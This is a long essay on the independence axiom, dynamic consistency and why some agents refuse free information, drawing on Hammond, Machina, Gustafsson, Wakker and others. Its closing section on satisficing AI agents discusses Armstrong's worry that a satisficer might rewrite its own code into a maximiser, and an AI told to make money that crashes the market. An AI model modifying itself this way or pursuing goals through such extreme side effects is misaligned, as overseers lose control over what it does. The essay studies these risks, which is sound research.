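In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond derived independence from consequentialism and dynamic consistency, two principles discussed earlier with Wakker's argument. Consequentialism is the principle that a choice depends only on what can still happen, and dynamic consistency is the principle that the agent's earlier and later preferences between plans agree.

In the simplest case of the derivation, the agent prefers X to Y. With probability p she will get to choose between them, and otherwise she will get Z. If she gets to choose, Z is no longer possible, so by consequentialism she prefers X to Y, as she would if Z had never been on offer. By dynamic consistency, she must also prefer the plan of taking X to the plan of taking Y before the chance event is resolved. Those plans are the mixtures XpZ and YpZ, so she prefers XpZ to YpZ, as independence requires.

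Anyone who violates independence must therefore give up one of the two principles, as long as only final probabilities matter to her. The naive and sophisticated versions of the cautious agent keep consequentialism but give up dynamic consistency, since they want to play safe before the news and gamble after it. The resolute version gives up consequentialism, because her choice after the news depends on a plan she made when other outcomes were still possible.

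Some accounts, including Ihor Kendiukhov's essay *On The Independence Axiom* on the forum LessWrong, define dynamic consistency as following through on whatever plan one makes. Hammond's result would be false under this definition, because the sophisticated agent meets both of its conditions and still violates independence. She plans to decline the news and play safe, and she does. She also considers only what can still happen at each point. The derivation needs the stronger requirement that her earlier and later preferences agree.

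Wakker's argument requires only one of the two principles, consequentialism. The resolute agent violates independence but never has to decline free information, so his conclusion holds only for agents who keep consequentialism.

### Risks already borne

Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) argued that people who violate independence have no reason to accept consequentialism. If an agent cares about the whole spread of outcomes she faces, a risk she has run still matters after it has failed to materialise. Machina compared such a risk to something she has already consumed. Someone choosing a main course may reasonably take account of the starter she has just eaten.

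On this view, the agent judges each option after the news as part of the whole original lottery, including the outcomes that chance has since ruled out, at their original probabilities. Suppose the cautious agent hears that her ticket is one of the first eleven. She still counts the 0.89 chance she had of winning $1 million with one of the other tickets. The whole lottery is worth 1 if she takes the safe option and 0.9901 if she gambles, so she still prefers to play safe. She needs no special resolve, because her preference has not changed. She can carry out whatever plan looked best beforehand, including a plan to ignore the signal, so free information never has negative value for her.

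The second Allais choice shows the drawback of this approach. If she learns there that she holds one of the first eleven tickets, she faces the same two options as in the first choice, but this time she gambles, because the complete lottery is worth 0.02 if she gambles and 0.0121 if she takes the sure $1 million. Her choice therefore depends on what the other 89 tickets would have paid, even though she knows she holds none of them. If she forgot what they would have paid and knew only that she could have a sure $1 million or the gamble, she would not know which she preferred. One commenter on Kendiukhov's essay raised a related objection, that resolute choice needs a special moment at which the agent fixes her strategy. Machina's agent similarly needs a starting point for her original probabilities, and her preferences between lotteries don't determine how far back it is.

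Looking ahead is no easier for an agent that violates independence. Decision analysts normally simplify a problem by replacing its later stages with estimated values. LaValle warned that this isn't valid when independence fails, because what comes later in one part of the decision tree can affect how the agent should rank options elsewhere. To trust her first choice, the agent would need a table that covered her views on everything relevant in "the future of the universe".

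In Machina's best-known example, it seems natural for an agent to take past risks into account. A mother has one treat that she cannot divide between two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which of them gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to choosing one herself. This violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is no better than either. The coin comes up heads, so Abigail wins. If the mother considered only her remaining options, she would want to toss again after every toss and would never hand over the treat. Instead, she gives it to Abigail because she has already tossed the coin.

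Gustafsson replies in *Money-Pump Arguments* that Abigail getting the treat fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly are different outcomes. Once the mother's outcomes include fairness, she satisfies independence, and the past matters only because it affects which outcome she can bring about. I think this reply is convincing for the mother, but the cautious agent can't use it to justify caring about the toss, because she does not claim that $1 million is a different prize after one history than after another.

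### The case against resolute choice

The resolute agent planned to play safe, but once she learns that she holds one of the first eleven tickets, she would gamble if she had no plan. Gustafsson considers six accounts of why she might keep to the plan, and finds that none works as a reply to money-pump arguments.

She may play safe even though she prefers to gamble. Gustafsson thinks this is plainly irrational if her preference already accounts for everything she cares about. The philosopher David Gauthier defended such conduct by arguing that following the plan leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no longer a reason to follow it, because she can now abandon the plan and prefers to do so.

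Adopting the plan may have changed her preferences, so that she now wants to play safe. In that case she has escaped the trouble by giving up the preferences that caused it, which does little to defend them. Or the plan may have left her unable to gamble, though people can usually break their plans. If she can bind herself in advance, as Odysseus did before he sailed past the Sirens, she has an option that the original problem did not include. Wakker stipulated that his agent has no such option.

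She might instead care about keeping to her plans. Some writers treat this as a second-order preference, a preference about which of her preferences to act on. Gustafsson would include it among her ordinary preferences, so that playing safe as planned and gambling against the plan count as different outcomes. He then asks why anyone should care about this difference. Merely having decided to do something gives her no reason to do it now, and caring about what she could have had earlier is like caring about sunk costs.

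In the remaining, more modest version, the agent follows her plan unless she prefers not to. This would not stop the cautious agent from gambling, since she strictly prefers the gamble after the news. The rule matters only when she has no preference either way. In that case, Gustafsson objects only to the claim that departing from the plan would be irrational, and he says nothing that rules out keeping to it.

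Gustafsson groups Machina with those who build the history into the outcomes. Machina's agent does not act against her preferences or revise them. Gustafsson objects instead that she cares about something a rational person would not care about, and he acknowledges that this objection goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice. Her defenders can reply that she cared about the whole spread of outcomes from the start, and that anyone who rules out this concern has already ruled out violations of independence. The disagreement is then about whether rationality requires consequentialism.

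Gustafsson's paper on sequential dominance describes a more concrete problem for agents who violate independence but keep consequentialism. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the cautious agent faces the first Allais choice or the second. After the toss, she can have the option she likes less for free, or pay 0.005 for the one she likes more. In the first choice she pays to play safe, since the safe option is worth 0.995 to her after the payment and the gamble is worth 0.9901. In the second she pays to gamble, since the riskier option is worth 0.015 after the payment and the other is worth 0.0121. Before the toss, she therefore has a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, and she pays 0.005 in every case. Taking the free option each time would have given her the same chances of the same prizes without the payment.

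Foresight doesn't help her, because she makes no choice until the coin has landed. A resolute agent would not pay both times, because she compares complete plans and sees that another plan offers the same prizes for free. Giving up consequentialism therefore protects an agent against a sure loss, which is the best argument for giving it up.

### Agents who want the information

Earlier papers started from an agent's preferences, added some consistency condition, and derived her attitude to information. *Attitude Towards Information and Non-Expected Utility Preferences* instead starts from the possible attitudes to information in the simplest version of Allais's problem with stages, and works out which preferences could go with each. It represents the agent by a choice function, which gives what she would pick from any set of options. It finds that an agent who violates independence is averse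 to information in some cases, as Wakker said, and wants it in others, so the violation alone does not determine her attitude.

This is compatible with Wakker's argument because he makes further assumptions about how she chooses. Under those assumptions, news about the single mixing event never has positive value. Whatever she does after hearing it, she ends up with XpZ or YpZ, and she could have had either without it. An agent who strictly wants this news must therefore violate at least one of those assumptions. For example, she might care about the stages by which chance settles the outcome, or fail to pick her favourite mixture when she is uninformed.

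Even Wakker's agent may want other signals, as the cautious agent wants the oil survey. Wakker also cited work by R. W. Hilton showing that some agents with preferences in a family Machina studied are averse to information, though not necessarily all of them. Predicting what an agent will do with a signal requires knowing her preferences in detail, what the signal is about and how she treats her own later choices.

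### Whether refusal counts against the preferences

Wakker hoped that theorists would count a sophisticated agent's refusal of free information against her preferences. LaValle was much firmer, calling independence normatively compelling and saying that giving it up leads to "a tangled mess of difficulties", although he was sure that he often violated it in casual choices. He had more doubts about the continuity axiom where outcomes have an ethical side.

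LaValle also thought Wakker had resolved a dispute among decision analysts. LaValle and a co-author had argued that agents who violate independence should choose before chance settles the event, while Gordon Hazen and Rakesh Sarin held that they should prefer to wait. LaValle thought Wakker's result made Hazen and Sarin's view untenable. This puzzled Wakker. He had shown that agents who always prefer to wait satisfy independence, so Hazen and Sarin's view amounts to saying that people who violate independence ought to satisfy it, a position he fully sympathized with.

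In his 1989 comment, Sobel said that the argument challenges the rationality of people who violate independence, but also that anyone who finds such violations reasonable should look again at the supposed proofs that refusing free information is unreasonable. He took the second course himself, and argued that if a person may reasonably prefer the safe option in the first Allais choice, then she may, for the same reason, reasonably avoid news that would lead her to give it up. Wakker comes close to granting this in his reply, admitting some "triviality" in the observation that an agent will, in advance, prefer her advance preferences.

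Someone on Wakker's side can answer that a consequence may be trivial to derive and still be hard to accept. Many people who like the safe option have never considered that they might also have to pay to stay ignorant, and some will change their minds when they see this. The argument gives the rest no further reason to change theirs, so it tests how firmly people hold their preferences between lotteries but can't show that they are wrong to hold them.

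Buchak argues in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that the agent is guarding against misleading evidence, which gives refusal a rationale of its own. A critic can object that the news about the tickets is misleading only by the agent's earlier standard. Once she has heard it, she thinks that gambling is right and is glad to know. The reply is that she must decide whether to listen before she hears the news, so she has to use the earlier standard. In Good's theorem, too, the agent values information before receiving it. The critic therefore needs a reason to prefer the later standard, and consequentialism alone does not supply one.

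Buchak also separates two senses in which refusing evidence might be irrational. It might be a bad way for an agent to get what she wants, or a failure in her pursuit of the truth. Someone who refuses evidence for practical reasons could then still admit that, as an inquirer, she ought to look. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this compromise fails. They ask how accurate the agent can expect to become about a single proposition, and they weight bad results more heavily, as Buchak's theory does with other goods. They can't reuse the Allais lotteries, because the agent's own probabilities determine how accurate she can expect to be. But they find other cases in which a cautious agent does better in accuracy by avoiding the evidence. They leave open whether this shows that avoiding evidence can be good inquiry or that this kind of caution is irrational.

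Kelsey found the idea that more information is always beneficial attractive, but he refused to treat it as a basic principle. He thought it should follow from a more fundamental assumption, and that nobody had yet proposed a suitable one. Still, he was happy for a theory of rational choice to exclude some people who refuse information. One of his examples is a man with a ticket in a lottery drawn in stages, whose overall odds of winning happen to equal his lucky number. The man declines to hear the result of the first stage because his odds would then change. Kelsey also set aside people who refuse a cancer test because they would lose their medical insurance if the result were positive, since that information reduces their options.

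Hammond's principles show why Kelsey's demand for a more fundamental assumption is hard to meet. Dynamic consistency would serve as one, because an agent whose later preferences agree with her earlier ones can always carry out a plan to ignore a signal, so she has no reason to refuse it. But dynamic consistency alone doesn't imply independence, since Machina's agent is dynamically consistent and violates independence. If one adds consequentialism, independence follows directly, without any premise about information. Wakker's argument therefore adds to Hammond's only if people find it obvious in its own right that free information is never bad. Many people do, but those who defend refusing information don't.

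### Resolute and updateless agents

In his essay, Kendiukhov compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before they found that geometry can be consistent without it. He argues that an agent can likewise drop independence without harm, as long as she gives up consequentialism and keeps to her plans, which is called resolute choice. He first wrote that sophisticated agents are also immune to money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that such agents may knowingly pay for what they could have had for free. Kendiukhov agreed, and concluded that resolute choice was the better alternative.

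Thornley also raised Gustafsson's dilemma with Kendiukhov, which is that a resolute agent either acts against her preferences or changes them. Kendiukhov answered that she does neither, because her preferences were always about whole courses of events, so she wants the same thing at every point. This is essentially Machina's position, and it has the same drawback, which is that her choices depend on outcomes that can no longer happen.

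Kendiukhov finds further support in updateless decision theory, an approach developed largely on LessWrong. A policy is a rule for what to do after each possible observation, and an updateless agent follows the policy that looks best from the standpoint it had before observing anything. It continues to care about possible worlds after an observation has ruled them out. Kendiukhov quotes Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in this area, who complained that every argument for utility he knew of assumes that agents stop caring about such worlds.

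A commenter replied that such an agent can still obey independence when it chooses between policies. Suppose an updateless agent faces Newcomb's problem with a free look inside the closed box. Its policy is to look and then take only that box whatever it sees, and the predictor is right about it 90% of the time. It expects $900,000, the same as without looking, so it has no reason to refuse the look. When it sees $1 million in the box, it still leaves the $1,000 in the other box. The agent is maximising expected utility over policies, and its preferences between policies satisfy independence, even though leaving the $1,000 seems to go against its values when that choice is considered alone.

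Kendiukhov largely conceded the point. He answered that economists and financial advisers apply expected utility to individual choices, and that independence fails there. He added that there may always be some higher level at which the axiom holds, but that this level may be of no practical use. This is a fair worry about using the theory to describe people, but it does not show that updateless agents violate independence. An updateless agent chooses whole policies, which it could rank by expected utility or by Buchak's formula, and it would violate independence only if it used Buchak's formula.

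His main example has a similar weakness. It comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme led by Ole Peters, and involves an agent that maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth. Suppose a fair coin repeatedly multiplies whatever the agent stakes by 1.5 or 0.6. Staking everything gives an average gain of 5% a round, but a win and a loss together leave the agent with 90% of what it had, so over many rounds it will almost certainly lose nearly everything. An agent that maximises growth therefore stakes less. Another commenter pointed out that an agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth also stakes less, and that agent satisfies independence. Kendiukhov replied that the two agents choose differently when gains add to wealth instead of multiplying it. A third commenter noted that agents who obey independence also stick to their plans, so the example would need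 a case in which the growth-maximiser follows its plan even though it would choose differently if it reconsidered its remaining options.

Whether an agent has reason to refuse free information depends less on which of these descriptions fits it than on whether it can act on a policy of ignoring the signal. An agent that ranks policies by Buchak's formula and reliably carries them out violates independence but has no reason to refuse the ticket news. If it instead reconsiders after each observation and looks only at what is still possible, it is in the same position as Wakker's agent.

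## Which information can do harm, and to which agents

The cautious agent who squares probabilities refuses to hear whether her ticket is one of the first eleven, but she would be glad to hear its exact number. In the first Allais choice, knowing the number would let her gamble if she holds one of tickets 2 to 11 and play safe if she holds ticket 1. With any other ticket, she gets $1 million either way. She would then have a 0.90 chance of utility 1 and a 0.10 chance of utility 2, which she values at 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 1.01. She values the choice at 1 without news and at 0.9901 with the news about the first eleven.

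The exact number is perfect information, because it determines the outcome of each of her options. The news about the first eleven is partial information, because if she learns that she holds one of those tickets, she still has to choose between a sure prize and a gamble.

### Perfect information and dominance

Schlee (1991), in *The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory*, asked which agents could ever be harmed by perfect information. He assumes that a continuous function V ranks the agent's lotteries and that only final probabilities matter to her. He also keeps a form of consequentialism, on which she values a prize in the same way whichever lottery it came from. Let u(z) be the value she puts on getting prize z for certain. Now take two lotteries with the same probabilities p1, ..., pn, one over the prizes z1, ..., zn and the other over z′1, ..., z′n. Schlee's dominance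 axiom is:

if u(z′i) ≥ u(zi) for every i, then V(z′; p) ≥ V(z; p)

In other words, replacing the prizes in a lottery with prizes that are at least as good never makes the lottery worse. Schlee's proposition is that, given the other assumptions, an agent finds perfect information at least as good as no information in every decision problem if and only if she satisfies this axiom.

Suppose first that she satisfies dominance. Her best uninformed option gives her some prize in each possible state of the world. With perfect information, she picks the best available prize in each state, so she always gets a prize at least as good. The states are as likely as before, so dominance implies that her informed lottery is at least as good as her uninformed one. Good's proof also starts from an improvement in every case, but then averages over the cases, as only an expected utility maximiser would.

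Now suppose she violates the axiom, so that every z′i is at least as good as zi but she prefers the lottery that pays zi in each state to the one that pays z′i. If she chooses between them without information, she takes the lottery that pays zi. If she learns the state first, she takes z′i every time, assuming she breaks ties in its favour, and so ends up with the lottery she likes less.

Dominance is a much weaker requirement than independence. Buchak's formula satisfies dominance because improving a prize never lowers the formula's total. The cautious agent therefore never has a reason to refuse perfect information. Threshold agents, however, can violate dominance because they are indifferent between sure prizes that differ in value.

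The proposition also shows that Wakker's argument applies to an agent who satisfies dominance only if the news she refuses leaves her with some risk. If X and Y were both sure prizes and she preferred X, dominance would make XpZ at least as good as YpZ, so her preference could not reverse. Schlee thinks this somewhat weakens Wakker's case against non-standard preferences. The effect is smaller in practice, since few real signals settle everything that matters to a choice.

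### Better signals that are worth less

A signal can get more accurate and become less welcome. The cautious agent's attitude to the oil survey depends on how often the geologist is right:

| Geologist's reliability | Value of choosing after the report, expected utility maximiser | Value of choosing after the report, cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| No survey | 2 | 0 |
| 60% | 2 | 0 |
| 70% | 2.6 | −0.44 |
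| 80% | 3.4 | 0.46 |
| 100% | 5 | 2.5 |

With a 60% geologist, the cautious agent stays out whatever the report is, so the report does her no harm. With a 70% geologist, a report of oil is just enough to make her buy, because she then rates the share at −6 + 0.7² × 16 = 1.84. But before the report, she sees a 35% chance of gaining 10, a 15% chance of losing 6 and a 50% chance of staying out. She rates this at −6 + 0.85² × 6 + 0.35² × 10 = −0.44, which is less than the 0 she gets by staying out, so she would rather not hear from this geologist. At 80%, mistakes are rare enough that she welcomes the report.

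David Blackwell gave the standard definition of a more informative signal in the early 1950s. One signal is more informative than another if adding noise to the first can produce the second. *Blackwell's Informativeness Ranking with Uncertainty Averse Preferences* (Li and Zhou, 2015) gives the example of an email service that loses one message in a hundred and a telegraph that loses one in ten. Someone with email can imitate the telegraph by throwing away one in eleven of the messages that arrive. Similarly, reversing the 80% geologist's report one time in six makes it only as accurate as a 70% geologist's. Blackwell proved that one signal is more informative than another exactly when every expected utility maximiser finds it at least as valuable in every decision problem. Good's theorem covers the special case in which the alternative is no signal at all.

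The theorem fails for more general preferences, as the table illustrates and as Hilton showed in 1990 for Machina's family of preferences. In *On the Nonexistence of Blackwell's Theorem-Type Results with General Preference Relations*, Safra and Sulganik (1995) found that for many types of added information there is a decision maker who will reject it, although they also describe conditions under which information keeps its value. Wakker's argument runs in the other direction, starting from an agent and constructing information she would refuse.

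These results assume that the agent chooses only after seeing the signal. Li and Zhou let her commit beforehand to a plan for every possible signal, and Blackwell's ranking then still holds for a large class of agents. Their agents don't know the probabilities of the relevant states and dislike not knowing them. An agent with the more informative signal can carry out every plan that the other signal allows, because she can add the noise herself. Similarly, a resolute agent can carry out a plan to ignore a signal.

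The converse, that a signal every such agent finds more valuable must be more informative, holds only with some restriction on preferences. Li and Zhou's counterexample is an extreme optimist who judges each plan by its best possible result. She values all signals equally, so we can't use her preferences to determine which signal is more informative.

Li and Zhou describe a tradeoff for the agent without commitment. A signal helps her choose, but ignorance can hold her to the choice she now thinks best. The cautious agent loses 0.0099 from the news about the first eleven tickets entirely because she can no longer hold herself to the safe option. Learning the exact ticket number also removes her ignorance, but it helps her enough to be worth 0.01.

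### News that arrives in stages

In these examples, information harms the agent only by changing what she later chooses, so her aversion to it is instrumental. An agent may also have an intrinsic aversion to information, and dislike it even when she has nothing left to decide. Palacios-Huerta (1999), in *The aversion to the sequential resolution of uncertainty*, suggested that people may prefer to learn the outcome of a risk all at once instead of bit by bit, and explained this preference with Faruk Gul's (1991) theory of disappointment aversion.

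Suppose an agent will win 4 if two coins both land heads, and nothing otherwise. In one version of Gul's theory, the value v of a lottery is the point at which the possible gains above v, weighted by their probabilities, add up to twice the weighted shortfalls below v. If she hears only the final result, v solves 1/4 × (4 − v) = 2 × 3/4 × v, so v is 4/7, or about 0.57. If she instead watches the coins land one at a time, heads on the first coin gives her an even chance of 4, which is worth 4/3 to her, and tails gives her nothing. Beforehand, she therefore values the lottery as an even chance of 4/3, which is worth 4/9, or about 0.44. Watching the first coin lowers the lottery's value to her by almost a quarter, although she has no choice to make and her chances of winning are the same.

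This agent cares about more than final probabilities. *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger, 2010) studies agents who value a two-stage lottery in this way, by replacing each second-stage lottery with the sure prize they consider equally good and then valuing the first stage. It shows that these agents always prefer to learn everything at once if and only if they satisfy a weakened version of independence. Under this condition, if an agent prefers a lottery to a sure prize and both are mixed with the same third lottery, she must not then prefer the mixture containing the sure prize. She may still switch from the sure prize to the lottery once neither option is certain, as many people do in Allais's example.

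Dillenberger then lets the agent act on what she learns. Perfect information is always the most valuable signal for exactly the agents who prefer to learn everything at once. It saves them from hearing the news in stages, and it lets them choose the best action in every state. Partial information also helps them choose, but it may not help enough to make up for the extra stage. For a broad class of these preferences, one can split any lottery into so many stages that the agent values it at little more than its worst prize.

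An experiment by Bellemare and colleagues, which Dillenberger cites, separated the intrinsic motive from the instrumental one. Subjects committed to the same investment for three periods, so they couldn't adjust it in response to news. Those who expected to hear the result after every period invested significantly less than those who expected to hear it only at the end.

Wakker's argument assumes that only final probabilities matter, which excludes intrinsic aversion to information. The cautious agent's refusal depends on this assumption. Suppose she instead valued the ticket news in stages. If she held one of the first eleven tickets, she would take the gamble, which would be worth 1.65 to her at that point. Otherwise she would have 1. She would value this prospect at 1 + 0.11² × 0.65, or about 1.008, so she would accept the news, because playing safe without it gives her only 1. Her preferences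 between ordinary one-stage lotteries would be unchanged and would still violate independence.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Wakker's lotteries have known probabilities. Some philosophers think a rational agent may have a set of probability distributions, none of which the evidence rules out, rather than a single precise one. Bradley and Steele show that information can make such an agent less sure of what to do, whatever the information turns out to be.

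In their example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent doesn't know how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The agent can bet on black, winning 3 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. Before she knows which urn the coin selected, the chance of black is exactly 1/2, so the bet is worth 1. Once she learns which urn it is, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because that urn might hold all the black marbles or none of them. The expected value of the bet could then be anything from −1 to 3. This happens whichever urn the coin selected, and philosophers call it dilation.

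Whether she should accept the information depends on her decision rule. If she judges each option by its lowest expected value, a rule called gamma-maximin, she would refuse the bet after learning which urn it is, because it might be worth −1. She foresees this, so learning is worth 0 to her and not learning is worth 1. The rule therefore requires her to pay any amount below 1 to stay ignorant.

Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which forbids an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. After she learns the urn, this rule allows her either to bet or not to bet, so she doesn't know beforehand what she will do. Under the distribution on which the first urn holds all the black marbles, the expected value of learning the urn is 1.5 if she then bets only on the first urn, 1 if she bets whichever urn it is, 0 if she never bets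 and −0.5 if she bets only on the second. If she pays a small amount to avoid learning, she gets slightly less than 1. Learning might turn out better or worse than that, so the rule allows her either to learn or to pay for ignorance.

They prove that this rule never requires an agent to avoid free evidence. By Good's theorem, an agent who had only one distribution from the set would do at least as well by learning and then choosing the best option under the updated distribution. The permissive rule allows those later choices, so at least one course the agent might take after learning is at least as good, under that distribution, as not learning. Not learning therefore can't be better than every course that might follow learning, so the rule can't forbid learning.

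This agent violates completeness instead of independence, because she doesn't rank every pair of options. Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities does better, and that we should condemn a theory only if it requires an agent to pay for ignorance. But if a theory permits her to pay, she may do so. Bradley and Steele compare her to a committee whose members each have one of the distributions. Every member would want the committee to learn the urn if that member could make the later decision alone, but none can be sure of doing so, and the rule doesn't settle who will.

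Unknown probabilities can also cause intrinsic aversion. *Preferences for partial information and ambiguity* (Li 2020) considers an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are green or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet on "green or yellow" has a known 2/3 chance of winning. Suppose an agent with this bet will first hear whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, she wins only if it is green, and there might be no green balls. If she values the bet in stages and assumes the worst at each, she assumes there are no yellow balls when she considers what she will hear, and no green balls when she considers her chance of winning after hearing "not yellow". These assumptions can't both be true, but together they lower the value of her bet from 2/3 to 0.

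### A laboratory test

In *A Test of Information Aversion*, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020) tested whether people would give up money to avoid such news. They recruited 115 people in Heidelberg and described two urns in identical terms. Each urn held 21 balls: five green balls numbered 1, five blue balls numbered 2, and eleven more that were either green and numbered 3 or blue and numbered 4. The researchers didn't tell participants how many of these eleven were green.

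The participants first chose between two bets on the number of a ball from one urn, without knowing its colour. One bet paid €10 if the number was 1 or 2, the other paid €10 if it was 3 or 4, and both paid €4 otherwise. Their winning chances were known to be 10/21 and 11/21, since the unknown division of the eleven balls didn't affect them. The participants then saw the colour of a ball drawn from the other urn and chose between the same two bets on its number, with €0.50 added to every payment. The winning chances were now unknown because, for example, if the ball was green, the chance that its number was 3 could be anything from 0 to 11/16. Finally, the participants chose which of their two bets to keep.

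An expected utility maximiser who treats the colours alike would never give up the extra €0.50, but 61.7% of participants did. Among participants who disliked unknown probabilities, as measured by other questions in the experiment, 76.9% gave up the money.

Dislike of unknown probabilities explains only part of this result. The published percentages imply that 37 of the 68 participants who were neutral towards unknown probabilities also gave up the money. Wakker's explanation does not fit well either. About 60% of the people who gave up the money had picked the same kind of bet with and without the colour, so they did not seem to be protecting themselves from a later change of choice. Everyone had also seen the colour before the final question, so those who gave up the money were turning down an informed bet, which is not quite the same as refusing information.

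The later journal version, *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion* (Kops and Pasichnichenko, 2023), reports that neither a wish to avoid complexity nor information of uncertain reliability could reproduce the results. *Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025) counts the study among the few experiments on how people value information when probabilities are unknown. The study does not test Wakker's case directly, because his agent knows every probability before and after the news.

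### Agents who doubt or misuse what they learn

An agent who satisfies independence can also refuse free information if she is not certain that she will update her beliefs by the standard rule. Neth (2023), in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that even a rational agent should not be certain of this. How her beliefs will change is a fact about her future, and a stroke, for example, could make them change in the wrong way. She may be uncertain about how she will update even if she in fact always updates correctly.

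One of Neth's examples is a race between two horses that seem equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so the agent doesn't bet without further information. The weather forecast would tell her which horse has a 3/4 chance. If she is sure to use it correctly, she expects to gain 25 cents by listening. But suppose she thinks there is a probability q that she will draw the opposite conclusion and back the wrong horse, for an expected loss of $1.25. Listening is then worth 0.25 − 1.5q dollars. This is negative if q is more than 1/6, so she refuses to hear the forecast because she maximises expected utility.

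Neth concludes that it is misguided to reject other decision theories for sometimes recommending that agents refuse free information, since expected utility theory does so too. Wakker's defenders could answer that the principle of never refusing free information should apply only to agents who are sure they will update correctly. Expected utility maximisers never refuse free information under that condition, but the cautious agent still does. She expects her beliefs about the tickets to be exactly right after the news, and objects only to the choice she will then make. The restricted principle therefore still separates the two theories, but an observer can't infer from a refusal alone that an agent violates independence.

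Whitmeyer (2024), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, studies agents who really do update wrongly, and measures the value of information by the correct probabilities. In one of his examples, an action gains 20 in one state and loses 30 in another, and doing nothing yields 0. The states are equally likely at first, and acting is worthwhile only if the chance of the good state is above 3/5. An encouraging signal should raise that chance to 9/16, which is too low to justify acting. An agent who overreacts raises it to 5/8 and acts, and the true expected loss is 1.875. The signal arrives with probability 8/9, so access to it lowers the agent's expected payoff by about 1.67. For any agent who overreacts, the loss can be made arbitrarily large by changing the decision problem.

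Underreaction is safer, because an agent whose beliefs move in the right direction but not far enough is never worse off with some information than with none, though it may miss opportunities. More information can still be worse for it than less. Suppose its beliefs move only half as far as they should. A signal that should lower the chance of the good state to 0 or raise it to 3/4 is worth 5 to this agent, because half the movement is still enough to make it act when it should. A more informative signal splits the encouraging result into two, one that should raise the chance to 5/8 and one that should raise it to 7/8. The agent now fails to act on the weaker result, so the signal's value falls to about 4.58.

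Whitmeyer considers a broad class of updating rules, those that distort the correct beliefs in the same way whatever the signal. He proves that the standard rule is the only one in this class under which more information never hurts and always helps in some decision problem. An agent that updates wrongly will still accept information that harms it if it trusts its own judgement, because it will expect to benefit. Neth's agent, by contrast, may refuse a forecast that it would have used well.

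## Agents that accept anything above an expected-value threshold

The cautious agent violates independence because she gives extra weight to bad outcomes. An agent can also violate it by not caring about improvements once a lottery is good enough. Some AI safety researchers have considered building agents like this, hoping that a system with a limited goal would have less reason to take extreme steps.

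The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who argued in 1955 that real organisms lack the information and computing power to find the best of all their options. He proposed that they satisfice instead. As *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) summarises it, they set a minimum level for each thing they care about and look for an option that reaches every level. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends satisficing as an alternative to training AI systems to optimise, also with several separate thresholds.

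*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) discussed a simpler agent with a single threshold for expected utility. In its example, the agent values every paperclip equally and has a target of nine. Once the agent is 90% sure that it has built ten, its expected number is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which meets the target. An agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible would use up everything within reach. An agent that wanted only ten would stop building, but might count them obsessively, because each count would make it slightly surer that it had ten. The agent with the threshold has no reason to keep building or to keep counting.

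*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a more practical reason for the same hope. The goals that people write down for an AI system usually leave out some of what they care about. For example, a system told to make money on the stock market might crash the market while doing so. An agent that looks for a good strategy instead of the best one seems less likely to find such an extraordinary strategy, although it also gives up some of the benefits.

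Armstrong's main worry about satisficers is that they may turn themselves into maximisers. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, so giving it a task yields at least as much expected utility as leaving the task to a satisficer. If a satisficer can rewrite its own code, becoming a maximiser may be the easiest way to reach its target. This argument shows that a satisficer would accept the change, but not that it would prefer the change to other plans that reach the target.

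### A limit on expectations, not on outcomes

This agent is easy to confuse with two others that also have limited goals. One maximises a capped utility, so if the cap is nine, it counts any outcome with more than nine paperclips as nine. The other maximises the chance of getting at least nine paperclips. The table compares how the three agents rate some options.

| Option | Expected number of paperclips | Expected utility, capped at 9 | Chance of at least 9 |
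|---|---|---|---|
| Nine for certain | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| A 90% chance of ten | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| A one-in-a-million chance of ten million | 10 | 0.000009 | 0.000001 |

Armstrong's agent accepts all three options, including the long shot that will almost certainly produce nothing. The other two agents strictly prefer nine for certain. They are expected utility maximisers with unusual utility functions, so they satisfy independence and Good's theorem applies to them. The agent that maximises its chance of success, for example, gives utility 1 to outcomes that meet the target and 0 to all others.

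Armstrong's agent is a threshold agent. It finds every lottery with an expected value of at least t acceptable, and it is indifferent among the acceptable ones. Its attitude to the other lotteries is a separate matter, and there are two natural possibilities. Let E(L) be the expected value of a lottery L, measured in the agent's own utilities. Under the two-class rule, the agent is also indifferent among all lotteries below t:

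score(L) = 1 if E(L) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

Under the capped-expectation rule, it prefers a higher expected value below t and is indifferent above it:

score(L) = min(E(L), t)

In both cases, the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher score. The rules differ when the agent can't reach its threshold. With t = 10 and a choice between a sure 2 and a sure 8, the capped-expectation agent takes the 8, while the two-class agent is indifferent because both are below the threshold.

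The capped-expectation rule averages over outcomes and then caps the result. No utility function can reproduce this by assigning a number to each outcome and averaging those numbers, because the rule's preferences violate independence. One commenter on Armstrong's essay nevertheless proposed the rule as a better utility function for a satisficer, and the replies treated it as a kind of bounded utility.

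### Choosing among acceptable options

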